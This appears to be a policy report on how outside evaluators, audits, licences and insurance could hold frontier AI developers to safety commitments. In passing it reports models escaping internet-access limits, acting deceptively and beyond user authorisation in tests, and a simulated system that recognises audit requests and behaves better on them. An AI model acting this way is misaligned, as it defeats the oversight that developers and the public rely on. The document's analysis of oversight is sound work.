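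Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter safeguards for a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability, and also for one that the company could not yet confirm was well below that level. A rule like this establishes in advance that doubt is a reason to act. But Anthropic called its decision proactive and said that the policy "allows" it to err on the side of caution, which sounds more like a choice than a duty. It kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. Caution also required fairly little sacrifice, because Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance and could still release the model.

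*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic also promised to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It had not published a definition when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision.

OpenAI acted on a doubtful result on August 7, 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that the Astra result and the Hugging Face incident had led it to pause some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest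 planned training run was still on hold.

The flag turned out to be right. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for certainty before applying the stricter controls, work on the model would have continued without them for over three weeks. By September 1, OpenAI had restarted the large training run and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release.

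Another pause followed on September 20, after a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems told reporters "didn't quite meet the bar". In tests, Astra had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

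These decisions involved real sacrifices. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when, in thezvi's judgement, Anthropic had the stronger model (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described holding back the newer model as part of the normal course of business. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping.

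The August pause was based on a written rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI applied them before it was sure that Astra had reached it. But the framework also lets the company's leadership reject its safety advisers' recommendations, with a board committee overseeing the decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. In September, OpenAI said that training would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so it alone decided when that condition was met.

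The pauses therefore look more like a developer choosing to be cautious than like a credible commitment. They are evidence that a developer will not always ignore a doubtful flag. But pausing may well have been in OpenAI's own interest, because another break-in after the Hugging Face incident could have been very expensive. Customers and governments still cannot infer what OpenAI would do if a pause threatened its survival.

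OpenAI's new monitoring rule comes closer to a commitment. When its monitors raise a top-priority alert about a model in training, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule sets in advance what staff should do when they are unsure, and a pause is mild enough to carry out often. But OpenAI can change the rule, and outsiders cannot see whether staff follow it.

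Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a stronger constraint, a halt to the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved OpenAI's guardrails. According to thezvi, the motion argues that AI companies say they cannot stop unless the government forces them to, and have in effect asked it to "tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry.

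### Whether a test should ever serve as permission

Some critics think governments should not make a model's release depend on a test at all. Depp argues in *Certified Uncertain* that no finite set of tests can show how a changing system will behave with every user, tool and setting. People create much of the relevant knowledge only by using the system after release. Small details of the setting can change how a model behaves. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model therefore got around the restrictions on its outside access and posted them on GitHub.

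Depp also expects that requiring a licence would itself cause harm. Large companies can afford the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the requirement would protect them from competition. Customers and juries might take a certificate as a guarantee of safety, and federal approval might block injured people's claims under state law. He would keep testing, but use it to find and correct problems throughout a system's life.

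DeVadoss is right that passing a test does not prove safety, and an average result can hide a high failure rate in a small group. In one of his examples, a system fails 2% of the time for most users but 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of its use. The system would have an 85% chance of passing an audit of 400 trials that sets a 5% limit on failures. A reliable guarantee for the small group would take about 31,200 trials.

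But somebody has to decide whether to release a model, and whoever decides will have limited evidence. Without a licence, the developer decides using the same tests, and has more to gain from a favourable reading than a regulator would. Depp himself writes that drug approval manages uncertainty without removing it, and a regulator could claim no more for an AI licence. His concern about small companies is a better argument for exempting low-risk models than for exempting the most capable ones.

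AI systems change, which is a good reason to make permission temporary. deVadoss proposes certificates that state a maximum failure rate, the level of confidence, the uses they cover and an expiry date. The certificates would lapse if the developer changed the system. Similar conditions already exist in other industries. An airworthiness certificate stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly, and American regulators can withdraw a drug's accelerated approval if later studies fail.

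Renewals can also use better evidence than the first test did. An auditor can secretly choose a random sample of real requests in advance and check the answers afterwards, so the system cannot tell which requests will be checked. In deVadoss's simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% recognises every ordinary audit request and fails 60% less often on them. The ordinary audit wrongly certifies this system 74% of the time, while the secret sample does so 0.2% of the time.

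Continuous correction works well for frequent, reversible failures, such as a customer-service system giving wrong refunds. It works badly when the first failure could be catastrophic, or when the developer has published the model's weights and can no longer withdraw it. An expiry date doesn't help in these cases either, so the decision before release matters most, even though it must be made on incomplete evidence.

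## What keeps the evaluator honest

An outside evaluator makes a developer's promise believable only if it reports its findings accurately. A developer that hires the evaluator, pays it and gives it access can reward a favorable report in several ways, even without asking for one.

### The parts of independence

An evaluator is independent of a developer if nothing the developer controls, such as the evaluator's fee, access or chance of future work, depends on what the evaluator reports. The bigger the difference between what it can expect after a flattering report and after a damning one, the less independent it is.

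| | What a developer can do if it decides | An arrangement that removes this power |
|---|---|---|
| **Who selects the evaluator** | Hire a lenient one, or drop a strict one | A regulator or a lottery assigns evaluators |
| **Who pays** | Offer too little for thorough work | A common fund pays a fixed fee |
| **Who controls access** | Shorten the test or limit what the evaluator sees | A law or contract fixes the access beforehand |
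| **Who may publish** | Delay, cut or block an unwelcome report | The evaluator publishes after a fixed time for removing secrets |
| **Who checks the evaluator** | Leave undeserved passes alone | Another body repeats a sample of the tests |

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still need their permission to test their models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection that limits how many requests they can send. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributes these problems to companies granting access voluntarily, so that "you have to stay on their good side".

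Developers also have a legitimate reason to control access, because a reviewer who studies a developer's security learns how to attack it. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest measures such as logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. These measures restrict what a reviewer can take away without interfering with the reviewer's conclusions, whereas a short deadline limits what the evaluator can find.

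If a developer decides whether to publish a report after reading it, customers will mostly see the good ones. Under the least demanding option Homewood and colleagues describe, the developer says only that a review took place. Customers would learn more if the developer promised beforehand to publish the result by a certain date, because they could then treat silence as bad news.

An evaluator that is independent of the developer can still have a stake in the result. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 model was new, points out that many evaluators share funders with groups that lobby to make evaluation part of the law. Leicht also thinks that alarming findings get more attention than reassuring ones, and that developers may not mind them, since a model that is frighteningly good at hacking is also an impressive product. These pressures encourage false alarms,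 the opposite of the undeserved passes that dependence on a developer encourages.

The shared funding has continued. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists Fathom, which campaigns for licensed evaluators, and a company that underwrites AI risks among the funders of the institute, AVERI.

### How repeat business softens a report

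Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of 3 on each examination, as in the earlier example with a fee of 12. After a favourable report, the developer hires it again with probability 90%, so it can expect nine more contracts on average, worth 27. After a critical report, the chance of getting the next contract falls to 50%, but returns to 90% if the evaluator is hired again. It can then expect only five more contracts, worth 15, so reporting one bad result honestly costs it 12 in expected profit.

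Softening the report costs the evaluator business only if somebody finds out. If softening earns the evaluator 12, and exposure would destroy business worth 100 across all its clients, then a 5% chance of exposure makes the expected cost 5. The evaluator does better by softening the report unless the chance of exposure is above 12%.

In Strausz's analysis, side deals limit what a supervisor can achieve, but an AI evaluator can favor the developer even without one. It doesn't have to invent a result, because it can call a finding minor or leave out a follow-up test.

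Car inspections provide large-scale evidence of this effect. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state fixes the price, so garages can compete by passing more cars but not by charging less. A garage that keeps a customer happy may also earn thousands of dollars from later repairs.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. A facility's pass rate was about 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional facility within a fifth of a mile, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car, its mileage and the area. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each extra competitor nearby, facilities passed roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

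Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. This suggests that garages with many neighbours were not simply testing cleaner cars. Competition also had a larger effect on cars whose tests were easier to manipulate. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, which the rules made easier with models from 2000 or earlier. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded most strongly to competition. Competition had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages.

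The effect of each competitor is small, and because the study is observational, something else about crowded areas could explain part of the difference. But these garages already needed a licence, and the state audited every one at least once in 2010, sometimes undercover. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 after these audits and customer complaints.

An AI evaluator has fewer clients than a garage that inspects cars, so criticising a frontier developer may risk a large part of its income or its only chance to study a leading model. A garage that fails a car risks losing one driver among hundreds. But more people read an evaluator's reports, so a lenient one may be easier to notice.

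### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that incentives can change what auditors report comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water.

The system had sensible rules. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

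Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. For the plants in the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
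- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same engineers also took back-check readings at plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements in both groups.

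| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-checks. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of auditors' readings in that range, compared with 14% of back-checks.

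Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The same firms were more truthful under the new incentives, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest ones. This is encouraging, because some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

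Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because of cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many stayed above the limit. One possible explanation is that honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power and water in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

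The experiment cannot separate the effects of assignment, payment and back-checks, because the plants got all of them together. Some may work only in combination. For instance, auditors could have taken a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody had checked their readings. Some separate evidence supports paying by accuracy, since reported pollution rose sharply in the new system when those payments began, but that comparison was not randomised.

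Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### What would carry over to AI

The numerical example suggests why the reform worked. Assigning the evaluator means it no longer loses 12 by being honest. A 20% chance of a back-check is higher than the 12% needed to deter a softened report, if the back-check exposes the softening and the evaluator then loses its other business.

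A back-check in Gujarat used the same equipment at the same chimney, but two competent AI evaluators can get different results from the same model because one writes better prompts or has more time. If a second evaluator disagreed with 20% of honest reports and 60% of softened ones, and 10% of reports were softened, only a quarter of the disagreements would involve a softened report. Punishing every disagreement would then mostly punish honest evaluators.

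In Gujarat, averaging many readings for each auditor reduced this problem. An AI evaluator might examine only a few major models a year, so chance would affect its score much more. Another body could still check part of the work cheaply by rerunning a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model and regrading the transcripts. This would catch invented results and careless grading, but not a danger that the evaluator never looked for.

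Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all trained to measure the same pollutants. Only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI models, and a firm that specialises in hacking shouldn't be assigned a biosecurity test. If only two organisations can run a particular test, a developer can stay on good terms with both, whichever one the lottery picks.

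An evaluator may also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a client takes time to understand, as in financial accounting. Longer assignments would suit evaluators who work inside AI companies. The evaluators would have more time to form friendships there, but they would not be hoping to win the next contract.

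The Gujarat auditors' main fault was reporting numbers they had not measured. AI evaluators may more often go wrong because they cannot see enough of the model or because nobody knows how to test for the danger. Better incentives would do little to fix either problem unless they also led evaluators to invest in better methods.

### Paying evaluators to improve their methods

*Both eyes open* compares bounties with vigilant incentives as ways to get evaluators to invest in better methods when a government cannot tell good evaluators from bad ones. In the model, an evaluator can invest in methods that catch 60% of unsafe companies, which lowers its payoff by 1, or use cheap methods that catch none. Companies can see which methods their evaluator uses before they decide whether to be safe.

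In one example, a company will be safe only if its evaluator has invested. The government offers the evaluator either a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches or a vigilant incentive of 1.2, which it must return if it misses unsafe conduct.

| | Evaluator invests, so the company is safe | Evaluator does not invest, so the company is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **No payment** | −1 | 0 |
| **Bounty for catching unsafe conduct** | −1 | 0 |
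| **Payment returned after a miss** | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty for catching companies that misbehave does not give the evaluator a reason to invest. The evaluator has to invest to catch anyone, but once it does, companies behave well and there is no bounty to collect. The vigilant incentive makes investing worthwhile because it rewards the evaluator when a company behaves well.

Bounties did better in the inspection game, where a bounty of 200 reduced carelessness to 1.25%. Developers in that game did not know whether an inspection was coming, so a few took the risk and the evaluator could earn bounties by catching them. With new tests, companies adjust to the evaluator's methods before it can catch anyone. Bounties are therefore more promising for surprise inspections than for developing tests that developers will hear about in advance.

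Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 evaluators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, evaluators stopped investing and companies behaved as they would have without any evaluators. With vigilant incentives, many but not all evaluators invested. Once every company was safe, some evaluators cut back on investment, which let unsafe companies return.

Vigilant incentives work only if the government finds out what evaluators miss. In the example, suppose it discovers a miss with probability d. An evaluator that does not invest keeps the payment with probability 1 − d, so investing is better only if the payment is larger than

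1 / d.

A payment just above 1 is enough if the government discovers every miss, but it has to exceed 10 if the government discovers only one in ten. For a danger that might cause one disaster in thirty years, evaluators could use useless methods and still collect payments for decades. A government that waits for incidents will also learn about the worst mistakes too late.

### Planting violations to check the evaluator

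Hiding something for an evaluator to find is one way to test whether it misses things. Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) develops this idea for a monitor whose work takes effort and whose observations nobody else can see.

Rahman gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid.

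A regulator could do the same with AI models. Suppose it plants a hidden flaw in one model in ten, and that a proper examination costs the evaluator 2 and always finds the flaw. The regulator pays 21 for catching a planted flaw and 2.4 for passing a model without one. An evaluator that passes every model without looking earns an average of 2.16 per model, and one that flags every model earns 2.1. An evaluator that properly examines every model earns 2.26 after costs, so it does better than it would by guessing.

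Unlike a fixed fee for each inspection, this contract rewards effort. It also avoids an endless chain of inspectors checking other inspectors, because whoever planted a flaw already knows the right answer. The colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat, by contrast, might have needed someone to check them.

Several organisations use this method. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes pictures of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens and sends people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers handed them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, includes images whose quality is already known among the tasks.

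A regulator could check an evaluator by slipping deliberately altered models in among its ordinary work. AI researchers have most of what this would require, since they have already altered models for audit games. Over time, the results would also provide an estimate of the evaluator's detection rate.

Bob's contract would need a change to suit AI, because a model may have real flaws as well as planted ones. If the regulator paid nothing for a flag when it had planted no flaw, it would discourage evaluators from reporting real ones. The regulator should therefore also pay for any flaw that another laboratory can reproduce.

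The rarer the planted flaws, the larger the payment for catching one has to be. At one model in a hundred, it would have to exceed 200. A dangerous planted flaw could also cause harm if someone released the model by mistake. Rahman suggests that a principal can sometimes avoid the loss from a planted violation by using a harmless signal instead, such as a worker changing the colour of his socks. For an AI model, the signal could be an odd answer to a rare phrase. But finding an odd answer takes different skills from finding a hidden ability to make weapons, so a harmless flaw may test an evaluator's diligence better than its competence.

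The scheme depends on secrecy. In Rahman's theory, the worker who commits the planted violation could tell the monitor about it, and then neither would need to make an effort. An AI developer's staff would probably have to help alter one of its models, and they could tip off the evaluator. The regulator can reduce this risk by building the altered models itself or by telling very few people about them.

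Secrecy can also make bribery harder. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows that a principal can benefit from randomizing a monitor's incentives and letting only the monitor know them. Suppose a developer faces a penalty of 100 and the evaluator gets a bounty of 50 for reporting it. A bribe just above 50 always works. If the bounty is instead 20 or 80 with equal probability, and only the evaluator knows which, the developer does best by offering just over 20. The evaluator then refuses half the time, even though the average bounty is still 50. Ortner and Chassang caution that random incentives are not always best, since the result depends on what each side already knows about the other.

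### The dispute over who selects and pays

Several American proposals, including the FRONTIER Act introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the government license private bodies to check frontier developers. Supporters call these bodies independent verification organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier could then lose business by being strict, as in the example of the softened report.

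Supporters often compare these verifiers with the bodies that check other dangerous products. Fortune (2026) published an argument that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly, that drug companies do not have the last word on their own trials, and that public companies do not approve their own accounts. But government agencies approve aircraft and drugs, whereas a public company hires its own auditor. Only the accounting example resembles a system in which developers choose their verifiers, and it has the same conflict of interest.

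*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by an employee of Fathom, compares independent verification to a crash test. On this view, a verifier should find out how dangerous a model is, not just whether the company kept its word. That is a good answer to the worry that a developer might faithfully follow a poor safety policy. But an evaluator that wants to test a model before release has to get it from the developer, whereas a crash tester can buy a car from a dealer. Crash tests also measure damage in an agreed way, while AI evaluators have no equally settled test for most catastrophic risks.

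Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes the main case for letting verifiers compete. It argues that governments cannot keep up with the technology and companies cannot be trusted to evaluate their own models, so the government should set the outcomes it wants and leave the testing to a market of licensed experts. Supporters expect competition to produce better tests and keep them up to date.

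If developers want a quick pass, verifiers will compete to provide one, as New York's garages did. But a developer whose own customers insist on a demanding test may want a strict verifier. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, told Fortune that large businesses buying AI models might demand audits to make sure the models work as promised and have no hidden risks. This could work for failures that would hurt those businesses, but they have much less reason to pay to protect strangers.

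A licence helps if the verifier is likely enough to lose it for bad work. In the example, the chance of exposure had to be above 12%, so a government that licensed verifiers but seldom checked them would achieve little. Alternatively, the government could assign several verifiers to developers itself and judge them on accuracy. They could still compete to develop better methods, but would no longer gain by pleasing a developer.

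### Letting insurers bear the risk

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Unlike a verifier, an insurer that wrongly judges a model safe has to pay for the damage. The insurer could also choose and pay the evaluator, and refuse to cover a release until it had seen the results.

Whether insurance leads a developer to have its model examined depends on how much of the harm it covers. In the earlier example, a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and the developer's own loss would be 200. An insurer that covered only this loss would charge at least 10 for an unexamined model. Examining the model would cost 9 plus an expected 2.5 for delay, so the developer would rather pay the higher premium. But if the law made the developer liable for the full harm of 2,000 and required it to insure against all of it, the premium for an unexamined model would be at least 100, and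 the developer would rather pay 11.5 to have the model examined and fixed.

An insurer with many clients may also invest in safety that no single client would pay for. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, and that added protection benefits a company that insures most of the street, but not the owner of the house. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could gain from a better test that all of them used.

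But insurers may be unwilling to cover AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box".

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their clients use, how clients manage them, or whether the safeguards clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers could price the risk but had not built the verification they needed to make clients reduce it.

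Insurers would need evaluators, and those evaluators would still need access. The insurer, rather than the developer, could choose and pay the evaluator, but the developer would probably still choose the insurer. A lenient insurer eventually pays for its mistakes, which is an advantage over a lenient verifier. But if disasters are very rare, it could collect premiums for many years first, and the losses from a large enough disaster would exceed its assets, so the insurer, like a developer, would have a reason to ignore part of the risk.

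### Public evaluators

A government could also examine models itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to see when public bodies do the auditing. The regimes included aircraft certification, medical software approval, nuclear power plant security and audits of company accounts.

An audit involves developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors. In general, public bodies do more when the information is sensitive, claims are expensive to verify, the risks are uncertain and many outsiders could suffer. They also do more in industries with only a few companies.

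Frontier AI has all of these features. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private evaluators could handle most audits of company practices and security, as well as tests that need only a model's answers. They estimate that the public body might need hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union.

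The comparison describes how governments have divided the work but does not measure which divisions prevented the most harm. It rests on the assumption that a regime works well when its auditors suit the risks they examine. The aviation example shows that extensive public inspection is possible in a technical industry, but a comparison of nine regimes cannot establish that public inspection would work better than private inspection for AI.

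A public evaluator does not depend on a developer for its next contract, and people may be more willing to trust it with dangerous information. But it may stop inspecting when everyone seems to be behaving well, which is the problem that delegating the task was originally meant to solve. Politicians who want a model released can also pressure the evaluator, and it has to hire people whom AI companies also want to employ.

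Bova and colleagues compare private evaluators with a government that inspects companies itself and is just as good at catching unsafe conduct. In their model, the government prevents more unsafe conduct because it never switches to cheap methods. But it also slows companies down when society would rather accept a small risk for faster progress. Private evaluators tend to give up in those cases because they cannot make enough companies safe to keep their payments. This advantage of private evaluators matters less when an accident would do great harm to outsiders, as it could with the most capable models.

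Stein and colleagues suggest a third option besides government inspectors and firms that developers hire. A public body would appoint a firm with the right expertise from a pool of private firms, with funding from both taxes and industry fees. This is close to the Gujarat system. The public body could also run some tests itself to check the firms' work.

Appointing the evaluator and paying it from a common fund would not guarantee it access to the model. A government institute that tests models only when developers agree also depends on their goodwill. Both public and private evaluators need a right to examine the model regardless of what their last report said.

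## How present laws and agreements meet the conditions

An outside evaluator can hold a developer to its promises if the developer cannot cancel or restrict the examination once it becomes awkward, and if the findings reach someone who will act on them. At the end of 2026, most arrangements for frontier AI let the developer decide whether an outsider examines its models. Illinois will require an examination but let the developer choose who conducts it. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can already require a developer to accept an examiner the Commission chooses.

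Three American states have laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as variations on one template. The federal government tests models only by agreement, but a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests by agreement. The EU's AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply with the Act.

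| Arrangement | Who selects and pays the evaluator | Guaranteed access | Who receives the findings | What follows a flag | How a developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code of Practice and AI Act** | The developer under the Code; the Commission for its own evaluations | "Appropriate" access under the Code; the Commission can demand access to the model | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission can require fixes, recall the model or impose a fine | Reply before a fine, then go to the EU's court |
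| **California SB 53** | The developer, if it wants an evaluator | None | The public, in summary | Nothing automatic; the state can sue over breaches of the law | In court |
| **New York RAISE Act** (from 2027) | The developer, if it wants an evaluator | None | The public, in summary | Nothing automatic; the state can sue over breaches of the law | In court |
| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from 2028) | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | Nothing automatic; the state can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No procedure for the audit itself; in court if the state sues |
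| **US testing agreements and June 2026 order** | The government | None | The government and the developer | The order creates no power to block a release | No published procedure |
| **White House Accord** (September 2026) | The developer | None | A committee of the developer's board | The developer decides | Within the company |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | The government | None | The institute and the developer | The developer decides | It can disregard the finding |
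| **FRONTIER Act** (proposed) | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | Records, staff and systems | The government and the developer at the same time; the public with redactions | Recommended fixes, and a possible emergency order if the danger is imminent | A hearing, then a court |

### Disclosure in three states, an audit in one

Under SB 53, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any third-party evaluations (Law Commentary, *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*). A developer that commissioned no evaluation can comply by saying so. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek a civil penalty (California Governor's Office, 2025). These rules help prevent lies, since an employee can reveal that a reported test never took place, but they do much less to encourage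 a developer to pay for a thorough test. New York adds registration and fees, but neither state requires an independent audit (Cooley, 2026).

Starting January 1, 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor each year. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed the Act's rules, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. The developer writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore openly drop a commitment and still pass its next audit.

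The Act sensibly bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the next year, so a strict auditor can still lose the repeat business that made softening a report profitable in the earlier example. Illinois does not license auditors or have anyone repeat a sample of their work.

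Unlike Illinois, which will require audits without vetting the auditors, California created a registry of AI auditors in September 2026, with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. A companion law, SB 813, establishes verification organisations to assess AI systems, but Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes that framework as voluntary, so California will not require audits.

The Illinois auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or testing models. An auditor could establish from documents that the developer ran a biology test, but might struggle to find out whether its staff had tried hard to do it well.

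The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe its reasons. The Act gives the two agencies no right to read the full report, even on request, so they would find it hard to tell whether a redaction was justified or hid something embarrassing to the developer.

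A bad audit has no automatic consequence in Illinois. The state attorney general can sue a developer that broke its own framework, for at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. In the inspection game, carelessness saved a developer 10, and a penalty below 12.5 could not deter it at any rate of inspection. On those numbers, the Illinois fines are far too small to deter carelessness alone. The audit will have to do so mostly through customers, directors and insurers who read the published version.

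Small penalties make false flags less harmful. A developer can also explain any deviation, the auditor has to include that explanation in the report, and the state would have to prove its case in court before collecting a fine. If Illinois raised the fines enough to deter carelessness, it would also need a better way to correct an auditor's mistake.

### Tests that depend on an invitation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, has agreements with major developers to examine models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes its focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The executive order of June 2026 added a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models count as "covered". But Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly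 rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, but under these agreements they still need a developer's permission. Their mandate is also hard for outsiders to see. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy.

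Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If developers feel unable to refuse, the government's access may be more secure in practice than on paper. But customers cannot rely on a mandate they have not seen, and developers cannot know how they would challenge a mistaken result.

The testing body looks fragile. It is now called CAISSI, because the president has told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, it has a budget of $10 million and no permanent head, has stopped publishing its regular assessments, and has been reporting informally to a White House office. It has continued some work, including helping to write the voluntary guidance on AI incidents described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.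 But its position leaves it especially exposed to the political pressure any public evaluator may face.

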